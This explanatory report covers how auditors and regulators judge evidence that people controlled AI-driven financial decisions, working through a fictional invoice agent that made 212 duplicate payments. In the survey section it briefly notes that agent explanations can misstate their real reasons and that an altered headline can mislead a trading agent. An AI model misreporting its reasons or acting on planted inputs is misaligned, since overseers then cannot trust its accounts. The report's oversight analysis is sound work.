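# Evidence standards for demonstrating human control over AI-driven financial decisions

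## What it means to prove that people controlled an AI-driven financial decision

An AI-driven financial decision is a payment, accounting entry, estimate, credit decision or trade that an AI system makes, or shapes enough that the outcome depends on it. The organisation using the system remains accountable for the result. When a result is wrong, the organisation's executives, its auditors, financial regulators and the courts may ask for proof that people were in control. They judge that proof mainly by auditing standards and financial regulation, much of which is older than the AI systems it now covers.

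A fictional distributor with shares listed in the United States uses an AI agent to process supplier invoices. The agent is a program built on a language model that can act in other software as well as write text. It pays an invoice by itself if the amount is under $25,000 and the match confidence is at least 0.95, and it sends the rest to two human reviewers. Match confidence is a score from 0 to 1 for how well an invoice agrees with the company's purchase records. From April to June, the agent handles 40,000 invoices, paying 36,000 by itself and sending 4,000 to the reviewers. On 14 May, someone lowers the confidence threshold to 0.90. By 30 June, 212 of the automatic payments, worth $1.9 million, are duplicates. The system log records the change of threshold but not who approved it.

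### Accountability, oversight, control and proof

The distributor's finance chief could say in good faith that people controlled these payments, but whether that is true depends on what she means by "controlled".

She might mean that someone is accountable for them. Accountability is the easiest of these things to have, because a company can assign it with a line in a job description. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) advises that every such tool should have a named owner who has authority to make changes and is accountable for the outcomes. (COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body funded by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives.) An owner without the authority to change the threshold, or to stop others from changing it, could be blamed for 212 duplicates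 but could not have prevented them.

She might mean that someone was watching, which is oversight. Suppose she received a weekly total of automatic payments. The average duplicate was a little under $9,000, and 212 of them among 36,000 payments would hardly show in a total. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. *AS 2201*, its standard on auditing internal control, describes some company-wide controls that can flag a possible breakdown lower down but aren't precise enough to address the risk by themselves. Her weekly total would be, at best, a control of this kind.

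A control is narrower than either. It is a defined action, by a person or a system, that prevents an error or detects it in time to correct it. The confidence threshold, the $25,000 limit and the referral to reviewers are all preventive. A weekly search of paid invoices for repeats would be a detective control. The case is awkward because no person did anything when 36,000 payments were made. If people controlled those payments, they did so through the rule, by choosing the 0.95 threshold, deciding who could change it and checking how it performed. COSO lists thresholds among the settings that need the same rigour as any other controlled system setting. The threshold change on 14 May may well have been the most consequential human act of the quarter, but its record doesn't name an approver.

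Control evidence consists of records from which an outsider can check that a control existed and that a person or system carried it out. The log entry of 14 May is weak control evidence because it shows that the threshold changed and when, but not whether anyone with authority agreed. The financial controller may have studied six weeks of results and approved the new figure by telephone, or a contractor may have lowered it to clear a backlog. The surviving record is consistent with both, so even if the controller did approve the change, the company had control but cannot prove it. The accounting firm EY thinks this is common. Its *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* says that many organisations control the final output but cannot consistently provide evidence of how it was reached, though it gives no figures.

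### Two ways for a control to fail

Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness separately. Design effectiveness is whether the control would prevent or detect the error if people and systems carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness is whether they did so throughout the period, with a competent person in charge. Under the PCAOB's slightly more exact definitions of failure, a design deficiency exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would miss its objective even if it worked as intended. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not run as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so effectively.

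If the score measures only how well an invoice agrees with the purchase order, a second copy of a genuine invoice may score as high as the first. A duplicate could then earn 0.99, no threshold would stop it, and the change to 0.90 would not explain the duplicates. The company could check this by looking up the date and score of each one. A steady rate of high-scoring duplicates from April onwards would point to a bad design, while a cluster after 14 May with scores between 0.90 and 0.95 would point to the change.

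Whether an unapproved threshold change is a failure of operation or design depends on the distributor's rules. If a written rule required the controller to approve every new threshold and someone changed the figure without asking, a well-designed control failed to operate. If there was no such rule, the necessary control was missing, and the deficiency is one of design. The log entry looks the same in both cases, so an auditor would want to see the rule as well as the log.

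The outcome alone does not show whether people controlled a decision. The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly, and they cannot infer that it works from finding no misstatements. A quarter with no duplicates would therefore have shown very little about whether anybody controlled the threshold. The duplicates by themselves do not prove a lack of control either, because under the same standard a control can have some deviations and still count as effective.

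### Internal control over financial reporting, section 404 and COSO

Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) gives reasonable assurance that a company's published accounts are reliable. The PCAOB defines it as a process that the chief executive and chief financial officer design or supervise, and that the board, management and staff put into effect. It covers keeping accurate, reasonably detailed records of transactions, and preventing or promptly detecting unauthorised uses of assets that could materially affect the accounts. It also covers assurance that the company spends money only as management and directors have authorised. In the payment case, this last element affects more than the duplicate payments. If management authorised automatic payment at 0.95 and nobody can show that it authorised 0.90, then authorisation is doubtful for every automatic payment that scored between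 those figures after 14 May, including the correct ones. ICFR can give only reasonable assurance, because people make mistakes, collude and override controls. But according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), management's ability to meet its reporting duties depends in part on how well its controls are designed and operate.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a run of corporate accounting scandals, makes this a legal duty. Under section 404(a) (*15 USC 7262*), a company's annual report must state management's responsibility for these controls and assess their effectiveness as of the end of the financial year. Under section 404(b), the firm that audits the accounts must attest to management's assessment. According to *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of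 Filer Status* (2026), a rule proposed by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the attestation requirement now generally applies only to companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $75 million, with exceptions for some low-revenue companies and for many in their first five years after listing.

That boundary may soon move a long way. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require attestation only from companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and 60 months of reporting. If the change were already in force, 80.8 percent of public companies would need no attestation, according to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), although they make up only 6.5 percent of the market by value of publicly held shares. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that Congress meant the lighter regime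 for young companies to be temporary and that the proposal makes it a permanent default. The SEC accepts that attestation can lead a company to discover or disclose a serious weakness that management had missed or misdescribed. A mid-sized distributor would still have to assess its own controls under 404(a), but it would lose the outsider whose job includes asking, before anything has gone wrong, who can change the threshold.

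Management needs a yardstick for its assessment, and the auditor must use the same one. The usual example is COSO's *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* of 2013, with 17 principles under five components:

- Control environment: the integrity, board oversight, lines of authority and competence that everything else rests on. In the payment case, this is whether the agent has an owner with real authority.
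- Risk assessment: finding what could go wrong, including through fraud or significant change. Somebody should have asked what a lower threshold would let through.
- Control activities: the actions that deal with those risks, such as the $25,000 limit, the reviewers and the approval of changes to the software.
- Information and communication: getting relevant information to the people who need it. The controller cannot object to a change that never reaches the controller.
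- Monitoring activities: checking that the rest works and reporting what does not. The new threshold ran for nearly seven weeks before the quarter ended.

### Who asks for proof

Management is the first to ask whether people controlled the decision, because it has to decide whether it can certify the accounts. It cannot rely on the auditor's work to answer, since the PCAOB requires auditors to obtain a written statement that management did not use the auditor's procedures as part of the basis for its assessment. If the distributor's executives want to say that people controlled 36,000 automatic payments, they need their own evidence before they sign.

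The external auditor has to decide whether to rely on the control, and the answer can differ between the opinion on internal control and the audit of the accounts. The opinion on internal control concerns one date, the year-end. Suppose the distributor's year ends in December, and in July it introduces a rule that no threshold moves without a named approver. If the new rule has run long enough to test, the auditor need not test the old arrangement for that opinion. For the audit of the accounts, however, the auditor can rely on the payment controls for April to June only with evidence that they worked throughout those months. Without it, the auditor has to do more checks on the payments themselves. A company could therefore finish the year with a clean opinion on its controls and still have no proof that anyone controlled the agent in the second quarter.

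A supervisor, meaning a public authority that examines financial firms, wants to know whether the firm was soundly run. The distributor has no supervisor, but a bank using the same agent would. The bank's examiners might care less about the $1.9 million than about the possibility that thresholds elsewhere in the bank, for loans or trading limits, can also change without anyone's name attached to the change. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes what a firm must be able to reconstruct when a trade goes wrong: what the agent knew, why it acted, and whether anyone had authorised the action. A supervisor may later ask about the same things.

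A court or an aggrieved customer wants to know who is liable for a particular loss, and so traces it back to a particular act. The distributor might argue with a supplier that kept a double payment, or with the vendor that sold it the agent. For an auditor applying AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement, and on how large that misstatement could be, rather than on whether one has happened. The same missing approval could therefore concern an auditor even in a quarter with no duplicate payments, when a court would probably have no case to hear.

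### Corporate finance and financial services

The payment case belongs to corporate finance, which covers work any company does, such as paying bills, booking entries and estimating doubtful debts. The tests in this area come from securities law and auditing standards, and they protect the reliability of the accounts. The PCAOB's *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* makes clear that this reliability is the sole focus of Section 404.

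Financial services are different because lenders and traders face rules about the decisions themselves. A bank that refuses someone a $10,000 loan for an unlawful reason has made no error in its accounts, so a perfect ICFR audit could miss it. European investment firms, for example, must test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time and keep records of their activity. A listed bank is subject to both kinds of rules. If it uses an AI system both to decide who gets a loan and to estimate losses on the loans it makes, the decisions are a matter for its supervisor and the estimates are a matter for its auditor.

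### What a language-model agent changes

Ren and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the existing rules for algorithms and models in finance, and find that language-model agents violate all three. Their evidence comes from trading, but the assumptions are just as easy to find in accounts payable.

One assumption is that the logic behind a decision is written down, so that somebody can inspect it. A language-model agent instead supplies an explanation in prose, and research in the survey shows that such explanations can misstate why the agent acted or which inputs mattered. The distributor is partly protected because its payment rule (pay if the score is high enough and the amount low enough) can be written in ordinary, readable code. An auditor can confirm that the software paid an invoice because its score of 0.93 exceeded the 0.90 threshold, but may find nothing that explains why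 the invoice scored 0.93.

Older rules were also written on the assumption that a system's state, the information it carries from one task to the next, is held in the firm's own books, which the firm reconciles daily. Agents can also store their own notes and conclusions. In the survey's fictional example, a trading agent reads an altered headline on day 1, records that a company's outlook is positive, and buys its shares on days 3 and 5. The review begins only after a loss on day 9. An invoice agent could go wrong the same way. If it noted in April that a supplier reissues invoices under new numbers, it might keep treating each reissue as a new debt. The ledger would still match the bank's records, and the mistaken note would not appear in either.

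The remaining assumption is that a validated version keeps doing the same thing, given the same inputs, until a controlled change replaces it. But agents do not reliably repeat their decisions on identical inputs, and a vendor that hosts the model can update it, so the firm may no longer be running the version it tested. Suppose the distributor had never changed its threshold, but the vendor had replaced the model on 14 May. Invoices that used to score 0.91 might now score 0.96. The control would then be weaker, even though the limit was still 0.95 and the company's change log was empty.

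Auditing practice relies heavily on this assumption. Under AS 2201, an auditor who has tested a fully automated control once can skip the test in later years if the controls over program changes and access are effective and the auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed. The reasoning is that software, unlike a clerk, performs the same way every time. That holds for comparing a score with a threshold, but it is much harder to defend for the score itself if the company cannot identify the model that produced it.

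Duplicate payments are easier to identify than bad trades, though. People can argue for years about whether a trade was sensible, but a company can determine whether it paid an invoice twice by checking its own ledger and the supplier's statement. Ordinary code that searches for repeated payments could catch most duplicates without anyone having to explain how the agent arrived at its score.

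## What auditors accept as evidence that a control worked

Before the distributor's auditor can rely on the payment controls for April to June, the company has to produce evidence that they worked. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's American standard on audit evidence, requires that evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The auditor needs less evidence when its quality is higher, but more evidence of the same poor quality doesn't make up for its weakness. If six managers say that the controller approved the new threshold, and all six heard it from the same colleague, their statements give the auditor little more evidence than one manager's would.

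The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk that the control does not work and that a serious weakness would result. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, automated controls generally count as lower risk if the company has effective controls over its computer systems. Complex controls, and those that involve significant judgement, count as higher risk. When a payment agent uses a matching score from a language model, the control is both automated and complex. Auditors should probably treat it as higher risk, because they trust automated controls on the assumption that software behaves the same way each time, and a language model may not.

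Evidence is appropriate if it is relevant and reliable. Its relevance to a particular control depends on how directly the test addresses that control, on timing and on the level of detail. A vendor's accuracy test from February has little bearing on whether anyone approved a threshold in May. Reliability depends on where the evidence comes from and how the auditor got it. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, originals are more reliable than copies, and evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly.

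When auditors use information the company produced, they must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over it. This applies even to the list of 36,000 automatic payments. If the agent generated the list and left out some of its own payments, no sample from the list could include them, so the auditor would want to compare the list with the bank statements.

ISA 500, the international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), uses the same two measures. Britain and Australia base their own standards on the IAASB's. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the British version, *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020). In an example relevant to the threshold, it states that a written record made at the time of a meeting is more reliable than a later spoken account of what people discussed. The FRC also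 warns that generalisations about reliability have important exceptions, since an independent source may not be knowledgeable. The vendor of the distributor's agent is outside the company, but may know nothing about how the distributor set its threshold.

The IAASB is revising ISA 500. The draft is open for comment until 15 December 2026, and the board aims to finish in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026). The Australian standard-setter expects the new rules to cover accounting periods that begin about 18 months after approval (AUASB, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026), which would be around the middle of 2029. Auditors would then have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, where today they need only consider it. They would also have to obtain evidence of reliability, by testing the controls over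 the information or in some other way. The draft has no special test for AI because the board chose principles over rules for particular technologies (IAASB, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026).

A companion proposal may matter more to a company with a payment agent. Auditors who follow the international standards must currently check the amounts for every material type of transaction, whatever the risk. According to the AUASB, the draft would let them rely on tests of controls alone, without checking the amounts, in some lower-risk areas if the controls reduce the risk to an acceptably low level. A process that had just paid 212 invoices twice would probably not qualify. AS 2201 would still require American auditors to check the amounts.

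### Asking, watching, inspecting and re-performing

The PCAOB ranks four tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance of the control.

Inquiry means asking people questions, such as asking the controller whether she approved the change to 0.90. If she says yes, she is mostly repeating management's claim that its controls worked, which is the claim the auditor is supposed to test. She may also be describing what normally happens rather than what happened on 14 May. Under both AS 1105 and AS 2201, inquiry alone is not enough to show that a control is effective. AS 2201 sometimes allows inquiry alone for updating earlier test results to the year-end, but only because other tests have already shown that the control worked.

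An answer suggesting that a control failed is stronger evidence than an answer suggesting that it worked. If the controller has never heard of the 0.90 threshold, the auditor has learned something important from a single question. The FRC notes that inquiry may produce evidence of a misstatement, though it ordinarily cannot show that there is none. Similarly, under AS 2201, auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

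Observation means watching someone carry out the control. The auditor could sit beside one of the two reviewers for a morning, but this would only show how the reviewer works that morning, and people may behave differently when watched. An observation in July would also provide no evidence about a threshold that changed in May.

Inspection means examining records, and AS 1105 gives the example of looking for evidence of authorisation. The log entry of 14 May does not provide that evidence because it does not include an approver's name. An entry with the name would, though it would not by itself show how carefully that person had reviewed the decision.

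In re-performance, the auditor independently carries out the control again. For an invoice that went to the reviewers, the auditor can compare it with the purchase order and the delivery record to see whether the reviewer reached the right answer. For an automatic payment, the auditor can check that a score of 0.93 exceeds a threshold of 0.90. The score itself is harder to verify, because replay, meaning running the same system again on the same inputs, might give 0.91, which would neither confirm nor refute the original 0.93. The auditor can still match the invoice by hand to see whether the agent's answer was right, even if nobody can show how the agent reached it.

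These tests mostly check whether a control operated. To assess its design, auditors often use a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. Under AS 2201, a walkthrough that combines inquiry, observation and inspection is ordinarily enough to assess design. At the distributor, the auditor could usefully follow an invoice that arrives twice. If the second copy scores 0.99, the auditor has found a design problem before drawing any sample.

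### Testing an automated control once

Auditors can test a fully automated control once and then rely on it for as long as the program stays the same, which the PCAOB calls benchmarking. They must still keep testing the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations. If a program blocks any payment that exceeds the purchase order, the auditor can test it with one invoice that is too high and another that is not, because the fixed rule applies to every later invoice in the same way. A language model is not guaranteed to be this consistent. If it wrongly scores 2% of a certain kind of invoice, a single test invoice of that kind has a 98% chance of being scored correctly, so one test cannot establish the error rate the auditor needs to know.

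Benchmarking also requires the auditor to tell whether the control has changed. The PCAOB suggests looking at whether the control corresponds to a defined program, whether that program is stable, and whether a reliable report shows when the company's programs were last compiled. It considers purchased software especially suitable for benchmarking when changes are unlikely, such as when the vendor does not let customers modify the code. But if the vendor hosts the model, it can still change the model even when the customer may be unable to. A contract that fixes the model version, together with a log of the version behind each score, would give the auditor some of the evidence needed to tell whether the model has changed.

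A program that has not changed can still give different results if its data change. The PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest from a table of rates, which gives correct results only if the table is correct. The distributor's equivalent is the threshold. After it changed from 0.95 to 0.90, the control was no longer the one an auditor might have tested before. The company's instructions to the model, known as prompts, and the purchase records the agent consults raise the same problem.

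The kind of input can change too. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for positive amounts that stops being effective when negative amounts begin to appear. COSO describes a similar problem with an AI tool that extracted contract clauses very accurately from clean digital files but much less accurately from scanned faxes. A language model may return a plausible answer when it cannot read a document, whereas a conventional program may reject the document.

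An auditor could therefore test the distributor's control in two parts. Benchmarking still suits the comparison with the threshold and the $25,000 limit, as long as the company can account for every change to those figures. The matching score needs fresh evidence in each period, and again after any change to the model or its inputs.

### Whether the technology or the process fails the audit

When a tool built on a language model fails an audit, the cause may be the tool's architecture or the company's failure to define its process. The tool's output varies, nobody can fully trace how the tool reaches it, and a vendor can replace the model overnight. But if the company never defined its process, no tool could have passed. Firms that sell rule-based software benefit from the first explanation and consultants who redesign processes benefit from the second, so it is better to test both against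 the payment case.

Suppose the distributor had used ordinary matching software instead of the agent, and someone had lowered the threshold on 14 May. The auditor would still find the evidence inadequate, because the log doesn't show who approved the change. Now suppose the company keeps the agent and defines every part of the control, including what counts as a duplicate, who may change the threshold and what record each approval must leave. On 14 May the vendor replaces the model without notice. Everyone at the distributor has followed the rules, but the auditor cannot apply April's test results to June's payments.

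Both explanations are partly right, but the undefined process accounts for more of what is in the distributor's log. The company can also fix the process without waiting for better models. Defining it includes deciding which steps need a language model. COSO recommends making that decision before assessing the risks, because conventional automation is sometimes more reliable.

### COSO's test of reliance

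COSO's February 2026 guidance advises companies to treat generative AI's outputs as claims that need validation, because the technology can be confidently wrong. By that standard, a score of 0.96 is a claim that the invoice matches a real purchase, and evidence other than the score has to support it.

The guidance also treats prompts as governed configuration, along with the connections through which a model retrieves data and the rules by which it transforms them. Each should have a version history, an approval process and a plan for restoring the previous version. In one example, which is very close to the distributor's agent, an AI system posts accounting entries automatically if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the entry triggers no policy exceptions. Any change to that threshold requires approval by more than one person, logged evidence, a sample of later entries to confirm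 accuracy, and regular monitoring of the model's behaviour. The distributor has a log entry without an approver. Checking a large enough sample of payments from the second half of May might have revealed the duplicates weeks before the quarter ended.

The evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI system. Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on AI when management depends on the AI's output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control is well designed or operates effectively. In COSO's example of reliance, AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting based only on that output. In its example without reliance, AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible for the control matches all or some of the items again and records the review.

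The distributor clearly relies on the agent for the 36,000 automatic payments, because the score is its only evidence that they matched. It also relies on the agent for the 4,000 referred invoices if the reviewers just looked at the agent's summary and clicked "approve", but not if they went back to the purchase orders.

The non-reliance example is lenient, however, because the person may re-check only "a sample of items", and COSO sets no minimum sample size. If the reviewers re-matched 59 of the 4,000 invoices, it would make more sense to say that the company relied on the agent for the other 3,941 and used the sample to test whether it should.

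When a company relies on AI for a financial reporting control, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for any other such control. The company should document the prompt, configuration and model version, clearly justify its choice of sample, record how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. If it doesn't rely on the AI, it can keep proportionately less evidence.

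COSO lists five ways of validating AI output, and they would not be equally useful to the distributor:

- Human review can range from repeating all of the AI's work to sampling exceptions. Sampling only the exceptions would be a mistake here, because the duplicates are among the payments that the agent did not refer to anyone.
- Performance testing uses a prepared set of cases to measure accuracy. The distributor could include several hundred invoices that it knows to be duplicates and count how many the agent would pay.
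- Multi-model validation compares the output with that of an independent AI model or a conventional algorithm. A second language model might make the same mistake as the first, so a plain search for duplicates is the better comparison.
- Data monitoring looks for anomalies or gradual change. If the average score rose suddenly on 14 May without any change in the invoices, someone should ask the vendor what had happened.
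- Third-party validation means an independent review, for example of the vendor's system. For vendors whose services form part of a company's reporting system, AS 2201 has rules on how much such a review proves. A report by the vendor's auditor that describes controls without testing them is no evidence that they operated, and one with tests is of limited use if it covers a different period or application.

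All of this is guidance, not law. The 2026 publication only explains how to apply COSO's 2013 framework to generative AI. It attributes the definition of reliance and the five methods to recent industry discussions and presents no studies of how well the methods work. One of its five authors works for EY, which sells audit and consulting services, and another works for Meta, which develops AI models. The EY author's views are not necessarily the firm's. A company can treat the guidance as informed professional opinion, but its auditor may ask for more evidence.

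Guidance written for auditors is less complete. The American Institute of CPAs, one of COSO's sponsors, issued a practice aid on AI in October 2026. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the aid advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, including indirectly through other parts of the business. It also advises them to consider how AI differs from standard automation when they assess risk, and to look at the quality and completeness of the data before relying on a system. The institute has not yet added detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI, which the distributor's auditor would need most. A second part of the aid covers AI tools that auditors themselves use. CalCPA, an association of Californian accountants, says older standards still largely govern those tools.

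### What a sample of payments can show

Neither AS 1105 nor AS 2201 sets a sample size, so the auditor has to work out what a given sample can show. Suppose a share p of all payments is wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen payments are all correct is (1 − p)^n. If the auditor finds no errors, the largest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

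By this formula, an auditor who checks 25 payments and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence that no more than 11.3% of all the payments are wrong. The distributor's actual duplicate rate is 212 in 36,000, or 0.59%, and the same formula gives the chance that a sample contains no duplicates.

| Payments sampled | Upper bound if none is wrong | Wrong payments this would allow among 36,000 | Chance that the sample contains no duplicates |
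|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 4,070 | 86% |
| 59 | 5.0% | about 1,780 | 71% |
| 150 | 2.0% | about 710 | 41% |
| 500 | 0.6% | about 215 | 5% |

A clean sample of 59 may be good evidence that a control works at least 95% of the time. But 5% of the agent's 36,000 payments is about 1,800, and if each were a duplicate of average size, the company would have paid out about $16 million by mistake. The same error rate would be tolerable for a clerk who handles 200 invoices, because 5% of 200 is only 10.

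The auditor also has to decide what counts as a deviation from the control. The FRC expects auditors to identify this in advance, along with what would show that the control had worked. If a deviation is a payment scoring below the threshold the software used, there may be none, because the software may have applied the 0.90 limit perfectly. If it is a duplicate payment, there are 212. If it is a payment that only an unauthorised threshold allowed, every automatic payment after 14 May with a score from 0.90 up to 0.95 is a deviation, including the correct payments. A sample of payments with no errors could therefore support a finding that the software worked, even though nobody had approved the threshold it applied.

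Sampling from the range where duplicates are likely helps more than modestly enlarging the sample. If 2,000 payments fall into that range and include all 212 duplicates, the duplicate rate there is 10.6%, and a random sample of 25 from the range would miss every duplicate only about 6% of the time. AS 1105 also lets auditors select individual payments that look suspicious or risky, but auditors cannot project the results to all payments.

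With digital records, the auditor may not need a sample. AS 1105 permits testing every item, for example when auditors can automate a procedure effectively and apply it to the whole population. Searching 36,000 payments for the same supplier, amount and invoice number qualifies, and takes a computer hardly any longer than searching 59. Testing every payment removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but the search can still miss a duplicate if the list of payments is incomplete or the supplier sent the second invoice under a new number.

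A full search by the auditor also tests the payments rather than the distributor's controls. Under AS 2201, the auditor's own procedures are not part of those controls, so finding the duplicates would not show that the controls worked. If the distributor ran the search itself every week and followed up the results, the search would count as a control, and the auditor could examine all 13 runs in a quarter. The control over threshold changes operates even less often. To test it, the auditor needs a complete list of the quarter's changes and the approval for each one, which no sample of payments can replace.

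### How auditors grade a gap

If the tests reveal a gap, the auditor must assign it one of three grades of severity under AS 2201. The lowest is a deficiency in design or operation. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough for the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. A material weakness exists when there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect, in time, a material misstatement in the annual or interim accounts.

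The auditor must report a significant deficiency in writing to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees financial reporting. If even one material weakness remains at year-end, the company's internal control cannot count as effective, and the auditor must normally issue an adverse opinion on it.

Severity depends on possible errors as well as actual ones. Suppose that $5 million would be material to the distributor's accounts. The duplicates came to $1.9 million, well below that figure, but the auditor also has to consider the other payments exposed to the same gap. If there were 2,000 of them, each for just under $25,000, they could total almost $50 million. The auditor would not assume that all of them were wrong, but would assess whether errors of more than $5 million were reasonably possible. If they were, a material weakness could exist even in a quarter with no duplicates.

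Another control, such as a weekly search for duplicates, could make a gap less serious if it were precise enough to catch a material amount. The missing approval, the lack of any search for duplicates and the lack of notice when the vendor updates the model might each be minor. But they all affect the same payments, so the auditor has to consider whether together they amount to a material weakness.

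COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may need to change because AI output is probabilistic. Companies might set tolerances for accuracy, bias, data leakage and other measures instead of a single pass or fail. Auditing already allows for this to some extent, since a control can have some deviations and still be effective. But a company's tolerance does not determine whether a weakness is material. The distributor's agent avoided duplicates in 99.4% of its automatic payments, which would meet many accuracy targets, but the mistakes still cost $1.9 million.

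### When the evidence is missing

Under AS 2201, missing evidence does not necessarily mean a missing control. Whether a control is deficient depends on what it allows people to prevent or detect, and the PCAOB accepts that some controls, such as management's operating style, may leave no documents. Smaller and less complex companies may also keep less formal records. Auditors can then combine inquiry with other tests, including observation, re-performance and inspection of informal documents. An email from the controller on 13 May agreeing to 0.90 would therefore be useful evidence even if the company's approval form was blank.

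Without such an email, however, the distributor has a problem, because a record is practically the only possible evidence of a past human approval. The auditor cannot observe an approval that took place two months ago. Nor can anyone re-perform it, because asking the controller to approve the threshold now would produce a new decision. With no record to inspect, the auditor can only rely on inquiry, which is never enough on its own. The reviewers' work is different, because an auditor can match the same invoices again and at least see whether the answers were right.

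The auditor's conclusion then depends on the company's rules. If they required written approval, its absence is a deviation even if the controller did agree, because the writing was part of the control. If they required approval but not in writing, the auditor cannot say that the control failed but has no basis for relying on it, and would do more checks on the payments themselves.

If much of the evidence is missing, the auditor may be unable to do the work needed for an opinion on internal control. Under AS 2201, the auditor must then withdraw or issue a disclaimer, which states that the auditor expresses no opinion. A disclaimer is not a finding that the controls failed, but the report must still describe any material weakness the auditor has already found. Losing all the agent's records might lead to withdrawal or a disclaimer if the payments were important enough to the accounts, but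 one missing approval is unlikely to.

Records can be lost unintentionally. The FRC notes that some electronic information may be impossible to retrieve after a certain time, so auditors may need to ask a company to keep it or do their tests while it still exists. If the vendor deletes the agent's logs after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in mid-July will find no logs from April or May, including those from the day the threshold changed.

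## Why records made at the time outweigh accounts written afterwards

If the vendor has deleted the agent's logs, the distributor's finance team could still interview the controller, search old emails and question the vendor in July, then write a long report on the threshold change. Such a report is a reconstruction, an account of a past decision that people put together afterwards from whatever survives. Auditors and courts usually give it less weight than a contemporaneous record, which a person or system makes when the event occurs or very soon after. They have good reasons for this, but those reasons apply to some facts much more than to others.

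### What a company fixes before a decision

A record made at the time proves little without a standard, written beforehand, to compare it with. Prospective recording therefore means setting out in advance what is permitted, who is responsible and what the company will record, then recording it as each decision is made. Before April, the distributor could have written down who may change the threshold, how much the agent may pay, what rate of duplicates would count as a failure, and what each approval must record. Its systems would then have captured the scores, payments and approvals as they happened.

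Suppose that the distributor had a perfect log but no criteria. For each of the 36,000 automatic payments, the log holds the score, the time and the threshold that applied. When the duplicates come to light, management has to decide whether the control failed, and it can choose the test:

- Across all automatic payments, the duplicate rate is 0.59%. Management can say that it always aimed to stay below 1%.
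- If 2,000 payments scored from 0.90 up to 0.95 and include all 212 duplicates, the rate among them is 10.6%, which would be hard to defend.
- If the test is whether the software applied the threshold it had, there may be no errors at all.

Each figure is correct, and the same accurate log supports all of them. A written limit of 0.5%, dated 1 April, would have prevented anyone from choosing among the figures afterwards.

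In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri and others, 2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, Mototsugu Shiraki describes the same problem in medicine. A doctor who overrides an AI recommendation can defend almost any outcome afterwards as clinical judgement. Shiraki therefore wants the record to include what the doctor was trying to protect, because otherwise someone can rewrite the reasons later to match the result. The contributors offer opinions rather than data, but the reasoning applies readily to a threshold.

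A company can also set its criteria so loosely that it never fails them. All 212 duplicates would have fallen within a 5% limit, for example. But an auditor who reads that limit in April can object to it then, which would be impossible if management had not yet chosen one. The distributor can still change its limit at any time, as long as it dates the change and applies it only to later payments.

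### The argument against reconstruction

People who explain a failure know how it turned out and usually have something at stake, so an outsider needs a way to check their account. The outsider could check it against the system's state at the moment of decision, but that state is lost unless someone records it. Running the system again may not reproduce it, and asking the system why it acted produces a new text rather than a record of the original decision. If nobody recorded the relevant facts at the time, an outsider cannot tell whether a later account is true, even if it is sincere and detailed.

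This argument applies only to facts that left no independent trace, so it does not cover a payment that appears on a bank statement. Some of its steps are stronger than others, and the evidence on replay is more mixed than it first appears.

### Knowing the outcome and having a stake in it

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told different groups different endings. People who were told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than people who were told none did. The effect remained when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

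The distributor's controller is in a similar position in July. She now knows about the 212 duplicates, which may change what she remembers of 14 May. A results table that looked reassuring at the time may now seem full of warnings, or she may recall doubts she never had.

She also has an interest in the answer. If she approved the change, she would prefer to have studied it carefully first. If she is unsure whether she approved it, it would be convenient to remember that she did not. The vendor would prefer that the threshold, which the customer set, caused the duplicates, while the customer would prefer that the model did. Their accounts may still be correct, but agreement among people with the same interest adds little, and the accounts need support from evidence that none of them could have shaped after the duplicates appeared.

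### What disappears after the decision

Besides the invoice, the agent's payment decision depends on the model version, the prompt, the purchase data it retrieved and any notes it had stored, all of which can change after the payment. By July, the company may be examining a system that has little in common with the one that paid the invoice except its name.

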